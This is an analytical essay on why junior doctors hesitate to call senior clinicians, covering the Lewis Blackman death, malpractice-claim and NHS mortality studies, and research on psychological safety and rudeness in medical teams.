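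The trainees' later requests depended most on how a supervisor had answered earlier ones. One trainee had asked a supervisor to examine a patient's abdomen. The supervisor asked what the trainee thought should happen. The trainee said the patient should go to hospital, and the supervisor agreed, apparently seeing no need for an examination. The trainee took this partly as encouragement to trust their own instincts and partly as a mild rebuff. A supervisor could easily mean to encourage a trainee without noticing that the reply also came across as a rebuff.

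Wiese and colleagues found that an intolerant or visibly busy supervisor discourages juniors from asking for help, but that this may apply only when the need for help is unclear. A junior might therefore still call a frightening consultant about a cardiac arrest, but not about a patient who seems slightly worse than an hour ago. In unclear cases, the junior also has the hardest time justifying the call.

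### Discomfort that made no difference

If personal discomfort keeps juniors from asking, the most uncomfortable ones should ask least. *Utilisation of in-consultation supervisor assistance in general practice training* (Sturman, Tapley and colleagues, 2018) tested this with far more doctors than any of the interview studies. Trainees in four Australian states and territories each recorded 60 consecutive consultations, noting whether they had asked a supervisor for help before the patient left. The study covered 47,915 consultations from 806 trainees, and 778 trainees also answered questions about how asking made them feel.

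The trainees asked for help in 11.4% of consultations. Those who believed that asking lowered the patient's opinion of them asked about as often as the others, and so did those who were more comfortable presenting a problem out of the patient's hearing. The study was large enough to make a big effect unlikely. At the edge of the statistical uncertainty, the odds of asking could have been 23% lower among trainees who preferred to present out of the patient's hearing, which would take the average rate from 11.4% to about 9%.

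Sturman and colleagues suggest that trainees may give little weight to their own comfort when a patient's safety is at stake. This is more flattering to junior doctors than the interviews are, and it should be taken seriously because it rests on records of what trainees did. Those who say they found it hard to ask may have asked anyway.

But the result may not apply to hospitals at night. The questions were about embarrassment in front of patients, whereas juniors on the wards mostly describe fear of the senior. In an earlier survey, 97% of the Australian trainees said that their supervisor encouraged them to ask. They worked mainly in the daytime, with a supervisor normally in the building, and had already spent at least two years in hospitals. Their reluctance to ask may therefore have been too slight to measure.

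Comparing trainees with one another could also hide the effect of worry. Less skilled trainees probably worry more about looking incompetent, and they also need help more often. If worry made them ask less and need made them ask more, the two effects could cancel out, and worried trainees would ask at an average rate despite holding back. The researchers adjusted for stage of training, which had a large effect. Trainees asked in 14.5% of consultations in their first six-month term and in 5.6% in their third. The researchers had no direct measure of skill or case complexity.

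Trainees who looked something up during a consultation had about 40% lower odds of asking the supervisor, a smaller finding that fits the Chicago residents' habit of trying other sources first. Some had presumably found the answer, but others may have found something that only looked like one, and the records don't show how many were in each group.

### Wanting to learn by deciding alone

Most of these causes fit one of the two failures. Fear of anger, worry about assessments and pride stop juniors from calling even when they know help is worth having. Inexperience, overconfidence and the belief that only an unavoidable call is justified stop them from realising they need help. The wish to learn is harder to place. A junior may judge the patient accurately, have no fear of the consultant, and still not ring because doctors have to learn to make decisions by themselves.

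Besides pride, juniors have a practical reason not to call. Wiese and colleagues note that when a junior asks for help, the senior may leave the junior in charge of the patient or may take over. A junior who expects to lose the case has a reason to keep quiet, and kindness on the phone won't do much to change that. The consultant would have to answer the question and then, whenever it is safe, leave the junior in charge.

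Unlike embarrassment, learning also matters to other people. Future patients benefit from a doctor who has practised making decisions, so the hospital should count some of that benefit. But the benefit has to be large to justify not calling. If the burden of a call is 1 and the harm of an error is 20, a junior who is 80% sure of a plan should stay silent only if a correct decision made alone is worth at least 3.75, nearly four times the burden of the call. That might be true of a decision that teaches the junior something lasting, but it is unlikely for the tenth similar decision in a month. In either case, the current patient bears all the risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

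Not calling is also a poor way to learn to make decisions. Kennedy and colleagues observed that some juniors made a plan before asking for support. A junior who does this practises the decision and finds out at once whether the consultant agrees. A junior who acts alone and is lucky may learn only that the patient was better by morning, which could also have happened with a worse plan. Juniors who call do miss the experience of deciding with nobody to check, but while a doctor about to become a consultant needs some of that experience, an F1 on a first run of nights does not.

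The wish to learn is therefore best treated as a separate motive from embarrassment. Both can lead to the same failure, in which the junior knows the consultant could make the patient safer but doesn't ask. But staying silent in order to learn is sometimes justified, when an error would be easy to correct and the junior is nearly sure of the plan.

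## Does the hesitation harm patients?

Some patients have almost certainly died because a junior doctor did not call a senior clinician, but nobody knows how many. Accounts of individual deaths show how it can happen, and malpractice claims show that similar failures recur. Researchers have also found higher mortality in NHS hospitals whose juniors rate their out-of-hours supervision poorly. But none of this evidence separates the effect of hesitation from the effects of inexperience, understaffing and seniors who don't come when asked.

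### Lewis Blackman, November 2000

Lewis Blackman was 15 when he had elective surgery for a sunken breastbone at the Medical University of South Carolina on a Thursday. He died the following Monday. The fullest account is a 2002 newspaper article by John Monk, which Health Beat's *When Residents Are Not Supervised* (2010) reprinted with comments. Monk drew on the hospital's notes and a diary in which Lewis's mother, Helen Haskell, reconstructed what had happened. The chief resident, the most senior of the junior doctors named in the article, did not return Monk's calls, so the article does not include his version of events.

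After the operation, doctors gave Lewis Toradol, a painkiller that can cause ulcers and internal bleeding. His surgeon, Edward Tagge, left for the weekend on Friday night. Another surgeon examined Lewis at 9 a.m. on Saturday and found no sign of infection. No senior clinician saw him again until the emergency in which he died. Haskell says the attending on call did not come to the hospital on Sunday, when the doctor looking after Lewis was an intern a few months out of osteopathic school.

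At 6:30 on Sunday morning, Lewis felt a sudden pain in his upper abdomen, away from the wound, and rated it five out of five. A nurse attributed it to gas and wanted him to walk. A medical expert who later studied the case said that such pain would ordinarily be a reason to call an attending. The nurse could have asked the intern to call the attending or called herself. During the afternoon, Lewis's belly grew hard and swollen, his temperature fell and he broke into a cold sweat. Haskell repeatedly asked for a senior doctor, but the intern came instead. The intern now had worrying signs and a direct request from the family, but still nobody called the attending. Haskell never learned who had decided to drop her request.

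At 6:26 p.m. a nurse wrote in the notes, "Parent requesting upper level M.D." The chief resident came at 8 p.m. and diagnosed a probable ileus, in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. He recorded a heart rate in the 80s, but at about the same time a nurse recorded 126. Counting again could have resolved the discrepancy.

The visit escalated the case only to another junior doctor, the chief resident. Haskell was the only person still pressing for a call to a senior clinician, but she mistook the chief resident for one and stopped asking.

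By midnight Lewis's heart rate was 142. Haskell writes in her account for PSMF, a patient-safety foundation, that his falling oxygen level set off an alarm and the nurse turned the monitor off so he could sleep. On Monday morning the staff could not get a blood pressure reading. They concluded that the equipment was faulty, and the intern and nurses spent more than two hours looking for a machine or cuff that worked. Haskell counts 12 attempts with seven instruments. A second-year resident then announced a normal reading. According to Haskell, the attendings were in surgery by then, so a call would have meant interrupting an operation.

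Lewis collapsed at about noon, and doctors recorded his death at 1:23 p.m., 31 hours after the pain began. The autopsy found a perforated ulcer and almost three litres of blood and digestive fluid in his abdomen.

### Whether a call would have saved him

Tagge later told Haskell that the residents should have called him. Experts who reviewed the notes for the family's lawyer thought a senior doctor would have ordered a blood count, a routine test costing about $30 that would probably have revealed the bleeding. AARP's *Fatal Mistakes* (2004) reports that a resident eventually ordered a blood test, but that a computer failure delayed the results and they explained little. Haskell says nobody ever did the blood count.

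Tagge was less sure that a senior doctor would have found the cause. Blood from an ulcer like this one normally passes into the gut, where it produces obvious signs, but Lewis's collected in the abdominal cavity. Tagge said that many doctors, possibly including himself, would have missed the bleeding. Both sides could have been biased. The lawyer's experts already knew that Lewis had bled to death, and Tagge was speaking about his own patient and colleagues, although he accepted responsibility for the death.

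A call was worth making even if there was only a modest chance that a senior doctor would order the right test in time. But that uncertainty makes the case weaker evidence that hesitation caused harm, because a call might have made no difference.

It is also unclear why nobody called. Tagge said bowel blockages were common after this operation, and that this was one reason the residents did not do more. If so, they resembled the overconfident junior in the invented example. Health Beat's writer suspected both overconfidence and an unwillingness to admit weakness. Haskell remembered the intern as "extremely downcast" when she questioned the intern's judgement, which could mean hurt pride or private doubt. Nobody seems to have published the intern's own explanation.

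The failure to call was one of several. According to the notes, Lewis was not producing urine after the operation. This made Toradol more dangerous. The staff also put him on a cancer ward because the surgical ward was full. The hospital's insurer paid the family $950,000 without a lawsuit. The hospital now requires staff to call an attending if a family asks for one, and a South Carolina law named after Lewis requires hospitals to tell patients how to get help.

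### What claims reviewers found

*Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) looked for similar failures in US malpractice claims. Specialist doctors read random samples of closed claims from five insurers, along with the medical records, and judged whether an error had harmed the patient. They found 889 such cases. In 240 of them (27%), a trainee played at least a moderately important part, and a third of those 240 patients died.

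The reviewers could name several causes for each case, and on average they named nearly four for the trainees' cases.

| Contributing factor | Trainee cases (240) | Other cases (649) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judgement | 72% | 69% |
| Lack of technical competence or knowledge | 58% | 42% |
| Lack of supervision | 54% | 7% |
| Problems handing over a patient | 19% | 13% |
| Heavy workload or too few staff | 19% | 5% |
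| Fatigue | 5% | 1% |

Supervision and handovers belong to a wider group, failures of teamwork, which contributed to 70% of the trainees' cases and 29% of the others.

The gap between 54% and 7% is mostly a matter of definition, because a fully trained surgeon usually has no supervisor. The 54% is more informative by itself, because it means that in 129 cases a doctor who read the whole file thought better supervision might have made a difference.

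At least 62 of the 240 cases must have involved both an error in judgement and a lack of supervision, since 173 involved the first and 129 the second. In some of these, the junior may have misjudged the patient and so seen no reason to call. In others, the junior may have known they were unsure, and the reviewers may have counted the decision not to call as the error in judgement. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of case.

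### A junior who did not call, or a senior who did not come

"Lack of supervision" can mean that an attending ignored a call, skipped a routine visit, or was never called. Singh and colleagues report that attendings' failure to supervise was at issue in 106 of the 129 cases, and that senior residents and attendings had both failed in another 16. These figures don't show which kind of failure occurred, so they don't establish that attendings were responsible for nearly all of the harm.

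*Attending Needed at Bedside for Emergency Abdominal DX*, a case study from Harvard RMF, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a resident who did call. The resident examined a patient at 6 p.m., found a firm, swollen abdomen with signs of irritation inside it, and told both the chief resident and the covering attending. The attending was still in the building but left without seeing the patient, who was in agony that evening and still rated her pain ten out of ten at 11 p.m. A reviewer could fairly record a lack of supervision here, but encouraging the resident to call would not have helped.

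After a complaint about the care of a woman with a perforated bowel, New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner recommended that the hospital provide evidence that it told new surgical juniors to call the on-call consultant at any time about a patient who worried them, and that it had introduced a dedicated surgical registrar at night. The instruction would help juniors who were unsure whether a call was welcome, and the registrar would help those who had nobody suitable nearby to ask.

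Caprice Greenberg and colleagues came closer to isolating the failure to call in *Patterns of Communication Breakdowns Resulting in Injury to Surgical Patients* (2007). They reviewed 444 surgical claims and found 60 in which a communication breakdown harmed the patient. One of the most common breakdowns was a resident not telling the attending surgeon about a critical event. This problem prompted the group's later study at four Harvard hospitals. The 444 claims seem to come from the same programme of reviews as those of Singh and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

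Greenberg and colleagues also found that most of the breakdowns occurred between people of unequal status, which fits what juniors say about being afraid to call. This doesn't show that status causes breakdowns, because nearly every conversation between a resident and an attending is between unequals, including those that go well. Showing that would require comparing the failed conversations with successful ones, and claims files contain few successful ones.

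### Why claims cannot give a rate

Even if poor supervision contributed to every one of the 240 trainees' cases, it might still rarely harm patients. To calculate the risk, researchers would need to know how often juniors worked with just as little help and the patient recovered, but those recoveries don't lead to claims. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Resident Duty Hours* (2009), nobody knows what proportion of errors residents make relative to other healthcare workers either.

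Cases that become claims are unusual. Singh and colleagues call them the "tip of the iceberg" and note that severe injuries are overrepresented among them. Communication failures may be too, perhaps because a family who asked for a senior doctor and didn't get one has more reason to complain than a family who never knew that a junior had hesitated. An overconfident junior may also reassure a family so well that they never suspect an error.

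The reviewers also knew how badly each patient had done, so decisions that seemed ordinary at the time may have looked reckless in hindsight. Usually only one reviewer read each file. When Singh and colleagues had a second doctor reread a tenth of the files, agreement on whether an error had occurred was reasonable, but the estimate was very imprecise.

The errors are also old, dating from 1979 to 2001, before the US limited residents' working hours in 2003. Supervision problems were already becoming less common, contributing to 61% of the trainees' cases up to 1993 and 47% of the later ones.

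The share was lower again in newer US claims, closed between 2012 and 2016. Myers, Gartland and colleagues (2020) found inadequate supervision in about a quarter of the cases in which a trainee was directly involved in the harm. Supervision may have improved, but the fall from a half to a quarter may partly reflect the use of a different database, which codes causes in its own way. Most of the supervision failures in the newer claims concerned procedures, where a phone call may not be enough because a junior who is about to puncture the wrong structure needs a senior in the room.

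### Mortality in 81 NHS trusts

Comparing whole hospitals avoids some of these problems, because it includes patients who did well and those who never sued. In *Supervision, scheduling, satisfaction and shared working*, Barton, Richardson and colleagues (2023) matched juniors' answers in the GMC's annual survey with death rates at 81 NHS trusts (organisations that each run one or more hospitals) from 2012 to 2019. They divided the number of patients who died by the number expected to die, given the kinds of patients the trust treated, so a value of 1.1 means 10% more deaths than expected.

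Trusts with lower scores for out-of-hours supervision had higher mortality. This correlation, −0.44, was the strongest of the five that Barton and colleagues tested. The others were −0.36 for teamwork, −0.35 for daytime and night-time supervision together, −0.26 for rota design and −0.22 for overall satisfaction.

Squaring −0.44 gives 0.19, so supervision scores account for about a fifth of the variation in how trusts rank on mortality, which is a lot for a survey of junior doctors. The trusts' mortality figures had a standard deviation of 0.09, so a trust whose supervision score is one standard deviation below average would have roughly 4% more deaths than expected. If supervision caused all of this, it would be among the most important things a hospital could improve. The size of the association is a reason to suspect that other differences between the trusts explain part of it.

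Barton and colleagues overstate the certainty of the −0.22 correlation with overall satisfaction. They report a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, but with 81 trusts the probability would be about 0.05. The published figure makes sense only if they counted each trust once for every year, giving up to 648 observations. A trust has much the same buildings, consultants and patients in 2016 as in 2015, so the second observation adds little information.

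This error matters for the weak correlations but much less for supervision, because a correlation of −0.44 would be very unlikely to arise by chance even across only 81 trusts. The survey has had an out-of-hours score since 2015, and the five yearly correlations, calculated separately, range from −0.33 to −0.51. Even the weakest has a plausible range of about −0.12 to −0.51, which is clearly below zero. These results aren't independent confirmations, however, because any lasting difference between the trusts would affect all of them.

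The 2018 result depends on the method of analysis. In *Hospital Mortality and Trainee Experiences*, Barton, Richardson and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.47 for that year across 80 institutions. The later paper gives −0.33 for what it describes as the same data, but it used the ranks of the scores rather than the scores themselves. Ranking reduces the influence of extreme values, so a few trusts may have produced part of the earlier result.

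### What else could link supervision with deaths

For the supervision score, the GMC asked juniors whether they knew who was supervising them, whether they had to work beyond their abilities, whether the supervisor was competent and how good the supervision was overall. The score does not measure whether juniors hesitate to call. A trust can score badly because it has no consultant to call, even if its juniors would happily ring one, and it can score well while its juniors hesitate, as the 2025 survey showed.

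Trusts that can't fill their consultant posts may rely on temporary staff, and Barton and colleagues suggest that such trusts could score poorly for supervision. These trusts might also have too few nurses and longer waits for scans and beds, any of which could cause deaths whether or not the juniors call. The mortality measure adjusts imperfectly for patients' characteristics, so a trust in a poor area could have more deaths because its patients were sicker to begin with.

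Deaths could also lower the scores, because a junior whose patient has died may judge the supervision more harshly afterwards. Barton and colleagues reply that nearly every part of the survey should then correlate with mortality, and most parts don't. In the earlier paper, the correlation with mortality was 0.02 for workload and −0.10 for handover. This is a fair argument against the idea that deaths make juniors rate everything lower, but a weaker one against the idea that juniors blame their supervisors in particular. A junior who lost a patient at night has an obvious reason to think about the consultant who was at home, but little reason to mark down the teaching.

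A trust's supervision score weights all its specialties equally, so a small department with few deaths counts as much as a large one with many. The survey does not report results for departments with fewer than three respondents, and about a third of the possible data are missing. Even a perfect correlation across trusts would not show that the patients who died were those whose junior doctors had failed to call.

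Barton and colleagues describe the link between supervision and mortality as "undeniable" but say its causes are still unclear. Both statements seem right. In the earlier paper, they also warn against requiring consultants to be present 24 hours a day on the basis of a correlation.

### How to find out

Researchers could start by using Barton and colleagues' existing data to test whether mortality falls in a trust after its supervision score rises. Comparing each trust with itself over time, rather than with other trusts, would remove the influence of anything that stays the same, such as local poverty. It would not remove the influence of other changes that happen at the same time, as when a trust hires more consultants and more nurses in the same year.

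A study of individual patients could examine hesitation directly by recording when each patient first showed signs of deterioration, how confident the junior was then, when the junior called and what the senior did. But simply comparing early calls with late ones would mislead. Juniors call soonest about the patients who frighten them most, and those patients are the most likely to die, so early calls could appear harmful.

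Researchers could use the on-call rota to get around this. Patients don't choose which consultant is on call when they get worse, and juniors know which consultants answer kindly. If juniors call more on some consultants' nights, and similar patients do better on those nights, the calls may be the reason. But an approachable consultant may also be a better doctor. Researchers could check this by looking at patients the consultant sees whether or not anyone calls, such as those on the morning round. If these patients also did better, the consultant's skill would explain at least part of the difference.

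The most convincing test would be a randomised trial of something that makes juniors call more without changing who is in the building. Trials that put a senior clinician on the ward all night can't isolate the effect of calling, because the senior can notice problems that no junior would have raised. The trial would also have to be large to detect a change in deaths. If 4% of patients normally die and more calls would prevent one death in ten, researchers would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised whole hospitals. A smaller trial could measure cardiac arrests on the ward, or the hours between a patient's first abnormal signs and the first treatment by a senior. Shorter delays would not prove that more patients survive, but if more calls did not shorten them, it would be hard to see how calling could save lives.

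## Does psychological safety lead to more calls?

Juniors who expect the consultant to be angry have a reason not to call, which hospitals could try to remove. Psychological safety is a shared belief that the team won't punish anyone for asking, admitting an error or disagreeing. It probably does lead to more calls from juniors who already know they need help, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how safe staff feel, how many errors they report and how well they work after being insulted, but apparently not whether juniors who feel safer call senior clinicians more often.

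### More errors in the better-led units

The idea of psychological safety owes much to a study by Amy Edmondson, who later became a professor at Harvard Business School. She expected hospital units with better leaders to have fewer drug errors, but found the opposite. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of that name, describes how she compared eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire about the units to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

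The units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more detected errors. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with the manager's coaching, and about the same with working relationships and the unit's perceived performance. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Some units may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, but it seems unlikely that good managers made their staff careless.

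Edmondson concluded that the detected rate depends on how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Coaching also correlated more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than with errors that investigators also found in the charts (0.31), as one would expect if good managers mainly affected reporting. But with only eight units, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and even the 0.74 correlation has a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.95.

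Reported errors are a poor measure of safety. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and reports 10% of them, while another makes 15 and reports 80%. Managers see 2 errors from the first unit and 12 from the second, so the second looks six times as dangerous even though it is safer. If the hospital punished the second unit for those 12 errors, it would probably get fewer reports the next year without preventing any errors.

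The number of calls is similarly hard to interpret. Juniors on a ward may rarely call because their patients are doing well, or because the juniors are very capable or very frightened. A study of psychological safety and calls would therefore need a list of critical events fixed in advance, as in the Harvard study.

### What the questionnaire measures

Three years later, Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined team psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Once she allowed for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own abilities made no difference to this behaviour.

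Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close group may be reluctant to disagree with one another. She also says psychological safety doesn't mean being permissive or constantly positive. A consultant can tell a junior that a plan is wrong without making the junior regret having called.

The standard questionnaire has seven statements, and *Student perceptions of medical improv in Sweden* includes a version adapted for medical students. The statements cover whether members hold mistakes against you, whether they can raise difficult problems, whether they exclude others for being different, and whether it is safe to take risks. They also cover whether it is hard to ask for help, whether anyone would deliberately undermine your work, and whether the group values your skills.

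One of the seven statements is about asking for help, so some correlation between the score and actual requests for help is built in. The questionnaire may also miss the relationship that matters most at night, which is between the junior and the consultant. A junior could feel safe with the nurses and other juniors on the ward but dread ringing the consultant at home, who may be a different person each night. For night calls, psychological safety is perhaps better measured for each consultant than as a team average.

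In the 1999 study, Edmondson also could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust, according to *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper. She surveyed one company at one point in time, so the results can't show cause and effect.

### How one answer affects the next call

The Brisbane trainees said their later requests for help depended on how a supervisor had answered earlier ones. Encouraging answers also made nurses more inclined to escalate in future, according to *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*. One nurse who had called a doctor about a patient remembered feeling "listened to and safe" because he said he would be up shortly. Another did not trust a doctor who had seemed to fob them off.

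Castanelli, Weller and colleagues, in *How Trainees Come to Trust Supervisors in Workplace-Based Assessment*, found a similar process among 17 trainee anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand. The trainees began with some trust in supervisors because of their role and reputation, then adjusted it according to how the supervisors behaved. One trainee persuaded a reluctant supervisor to let them place a catheter in a large vein. The supervisor lost patience and took over, and later blamed the trainee for equipment that a technician had switched off by mistake. The interviews were about assessment, so they don't show what the trainee would have done when needing help at night, but the trainee would probably have preferred not to call that supervisor.

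The first invented junior, the embarrassed one, shows how experience might change the decision to call. This junior is 80% sure of a plan, feels half of the 20 units of harm that an error would do, and expects a call to carry a burden of 5. The junior would call about such a patient only if the expected burden were below 2. Suppose each call moves the junior's expectation halfway towards that call's actual burden. If the consultant answers kindly, so that each call has a burden of 1, the expectation falls from 5 to 3, then to 2, then to 1.5. After three kind answers, the junior starts calling about patients like this one. A single angry answer with a burden of 9 would then raise the expectation to 5.25, slightly higher than at the start.

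The halfway rule is made up, and Castanelli's trainees judged supervisors quickly, without calculating, but any junior who learns from experience faces the same imbalance. A junior who expects kindness calls often and soon finds out if the consultant is less kind than expected, while one who expects anger calls only in desperate cases and has few chances to discover that the consultant would have been pleasant. Edmondson proposed in 1996 that climates of openness and fear reinforce themselves in this way. A consultant could break the pattern by ringing the ward at 10 p.m. to ask how things are going, because the junior would then find out that the consultant is pleasant without having to risk making the call.

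Further evidence suggests that asking harms a junior's reputation less than Kennedy's interviewees feared. *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* (Conner, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 14 juniors and 32 attendings at three San Francisco hospitals. Both the juniors and the attendings said that juniors who admitted their limits earned more independence. Attendings could tell new juniors this, although the juniors would presumably believe it only after seeing it happen.

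### Leaders who invite questions

*Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006), the best-known hospital study of leaders' behaviour, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the US and Canada. It examined "leader inclusiveness", meaning that leaders invite other people's contributions and show that they appreciate them. Nembhard and Edmondson considered both parts necessary, because staff who are never asked will assume that nobody wants to hear from them, and staff who get a poor response to their first suggestion may not make another. Nurses and respiratory therapists rated the doctors in charge, since doctors might have overrated themselves.

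When a unit's doctors scored one point higher for inclusiveness on a seven-point scale, its staff scored about half a point higher for psychological safety. Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation between units. Doctors generally felt safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists, but these gaps were narrower in units with inclusive doctors. Staff who felt safer were more involved in projects to improve care. The number of staff per bed did not clearly predict involvement.

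Units didn't differ much in inclusiveness, so the differences in psychological safety were modest in absolute terms. A unit one standard deviation above average in inclusiveness would score only about 0.3 points higher for psychological safety. The same people also gave both ratings, so a nurse who was happy at work might have scored everything generously. Averaging the answers across a unit doesn't remove this problem if the whole unit is happy.

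The study also included almost no junior doctors. Of the 100 doctors who replied, 96 were fully trained and 4 were fellows. The study did not measure calls either. It is good evidence that staff feel safer where senior doctors ask for their views, but to conclude that juniors would call more, one has to assume that they would react like nurses and that feeling safer would lead them to call.

Surgical juniors, at least, describe something similar in *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*. They said seniors often assumed their openness was obvious, but it became clear only when seniors repeatedly invited questions face to face. Juniors who knew a senior well were less afraid to ask questions and more likely to ask for help. This is a problem out of hours, when a junior may be ringing someone they have barely met.

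### Rudeness in a simulated emergency

*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) used a randomised experiment to test whether unpleasant behaviour makes people ask for less help. Surveys can't settle this, because people who struggle at work may simply find their colleagues more unpleasant. The experiment put 72 doctors and nurses from four Israeli hospitals into 24 teams, each with one doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a severe bowel disease. The baby later got worse because a leaking line had let fluid collect around the heart.

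The teams believed the head of an American intensive care unit was watching them by webcam, but his comments were prerecorded. Before they started, 13 of the teams heard him say that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes later, he told them staff like those he had observed in Israel "wouldn't last a week" in his department, and that he hoped he wouldn't get sick during his visit. The other 11 teams heard neutral comments. Neither version mentioned the team's own performance.

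Three judges, who didn't know which comments each team had heard, watched the videos and scored every participant from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent).

| Average score | Neutral comments | Rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis overall | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Diagnosing the fluid around the heart | 3.18 | 2.15 |
| Procedures overall | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| Resuscitation | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| Checking the position of the breathing tube | 3.56 | 2.85 |

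The judges also scored how comfortable each person seemed asking teammates for help and how well each shared information. Rudeness lowered the help-seeking score by 0.38 and the information-sharing score by 0.51. Riskin and colleagues then estimated how much each drop contributed to the worse performance. Sharing less information went with worse diagnosis, and asking for less help went with worse procedures. Multiplying their coefficients attributes about 0.16 (plausible range 0.02 to 0.36) of the 0.49 points lost on procedures, or roughly a third, to reduced help-seeking. The paper labels the coefficients as standardised, but they are probably points on the five-point scale, because they add up almost exactly to the raw differences between the groups.

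The evidence that rudeness made performance worse is fairly convincing, although the main comparison treats 72 people as independent when the researchers randomised only 24 teams. Rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnostic performance. Riskin and colleagues attribute 52% to rudeness in their discussion, but that figure is for the full model, which also includes information-sharing and help-seeking.

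The role of help-seeking is less certain. The researchers randomised the rudeness but not the requests for help, so people who were doing badly for other reasons may also have seemed less comfortable asking. The same judges scored both performance and help-seeking, and may have given someone a lower score for help-seeking after watching them handle the resuscitation badly. The judges also agreed less about help-seeking than about any of the other 19 items they scored.

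GeriPal's blog post *impact of rudeness on meded performance* questioned whether the cause was the rudeness or something else in the expert's comments. The staff certainly noticed the rudeness, rating him 3.24 for it in one group and 1.21 in the other. But he had also told them that doctors and nurses in their country were not very good, which could have shaken their confidence even if he had said it politely. The distinction may not matter much for hospitals, since a consultant who snaps at a junior is usually also implying that the junior is not very good.

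The bigger limitation is that the experiment differs from a night call. Participants could ask only the teammates standing next to them, and the rude man was not one of them. If a stranger's insult makes people less comfortable asking their own colleagues, an insult from the consultant might well discourage calls to that consultant even more. Riskin and colleagues expect rudeness from a colleague to do more harm, but they did not test this. A junior whose confidence the insult has shaken might also ring someone else sooner.

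*Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017) describes a second randomised trial with 39 neonatal teams, in which the patient's mother was rude. Teamwork scores averaged 4.04 with rudeness and 4.43 without, according to the abstract quoted in gutsandgrowth's *How Rudeness Affects Performance in Medicine (and probably elsewhere)*. Training meant to stop rudeness from distracting staff prevented most of the harm, while a narrative exercise after the event had no significant effect. Such training could help staff with distressed parents, whom a hospital can't discipline, but when a consultant is rude, it seems fairer to address the consultant's behaviour first.

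### Feeling safe, reporting errors and calling

No published study, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have both measured psychological safety among junior doctors and counted their calls to seniors. The wider research is mostly about feelings and opinions. *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting* reviewed 62 papers from 19 countries, most of which relied on interviews or surveys.

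*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only studies with more objective outcomes, such as infections, falls and reported errors. It included nine studies with 17,926 participants, 88% of them nurses. Five studies found a significant relationship, but the reviewers could draw no clear conclusion about whether psychological safety makes patients safer.

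Part of the difficulty is one that Edmondson met in 1996, when units with better leaders had more detected errors. The explanation was that their staff were more honest. In two of the nine studies, staff who felt safer reported fewer errors, which researchers could explain by saying that safe teams learn from their mistakes. Either explanation may be true, but if more reports and fewer reports both count in favour of psychological safety, error reports can't test whether it works.

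Another of the nine studies, of 78 staff in a radiation oncology department, found that doctors felt safest of all the professions, but that groups that felt less safe were more likely to use the incident-reporting system. Filing a report is different from calling a consultant, and doctors may have thought the paperwork was someone else's job. Still, the result is a reason not to use how safe staff feel as a measure of whether they act.

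In the rudeness trials, researchers controlled who heard the insults and independent judges scored the results, which partly answers the objection that this research is all correlation and self-report. The trials show that the way people treat clinicians can change how they work within minutes, but not that a hospital can raise psychological safety for months at a time or that juniors would call more often if it did.

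### Training people to speak up

Hospitals often respond by training staff to speak up. Montgomery and colleagues write that attempts to get staff to speak up more, based on the reasons they give for silence, have so far not succeeded. They also note that people often don't do what they say they intend to do. A junior doctor may leave a workshop planning to call, then decide to wait when a problem arises at 3 a.m.

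Evaluations of psychological safety often don't measure whether staff speak up more. *“Just” Speaking Up Requires Increasing Psychological Safety* describes a hospital that added psychological safety to its staff training in 2023. A year later, the hospital's safety leaders checked the results by asking staff on one nursing unit to define the term and describe a recent event. The answers could show that staff had learned the vocabulary, but not that anyone had spoken up more. *Likelihood of Resident Doctors Raising Concerns Within an Acute Mental Health Trust* (O’Connor, Ibbett and Scally, 2025) surveyed junior doctors in Birmingham every month for 17 months, which is better for detecting change. But it measured how likely the doctors said they were to raise concerns, not how often they did.

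One reply is that hospitals have been training juniors when they should train seniors. A workshop may lower a junior's expected burden of a call from 5 to 2, but if the next consultant is angry, the junior has good reason to go back to the old estimate. Training seniors changes how they respond when the junior rings. Nembhard and Edmondson recommend teaching leaders to invite comments and show appreciation for them, but they did not test any training themselves. They cite a study in which nurse and physician leaders in intensive care spent 23.5 hours learning communication skills, after which staff rated leadership and communication more highly. This is promising, but it again shows only that opinions changed.

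### Doctors who see no reason to ask

A kinder consultant helps much less when the junior is overconfident. Suppose a junior is wrongly 97% sure of a plan and already applies the correct threshold, calling only when less than 95% sure. If the consultant were so welcoming that a call felt half as burdensome, the threshold would rise to 97.5% and the junior would call. But so would every junior who was correctly 96% sure, and the consultant would lose sleep to many calls that weren't worth making.

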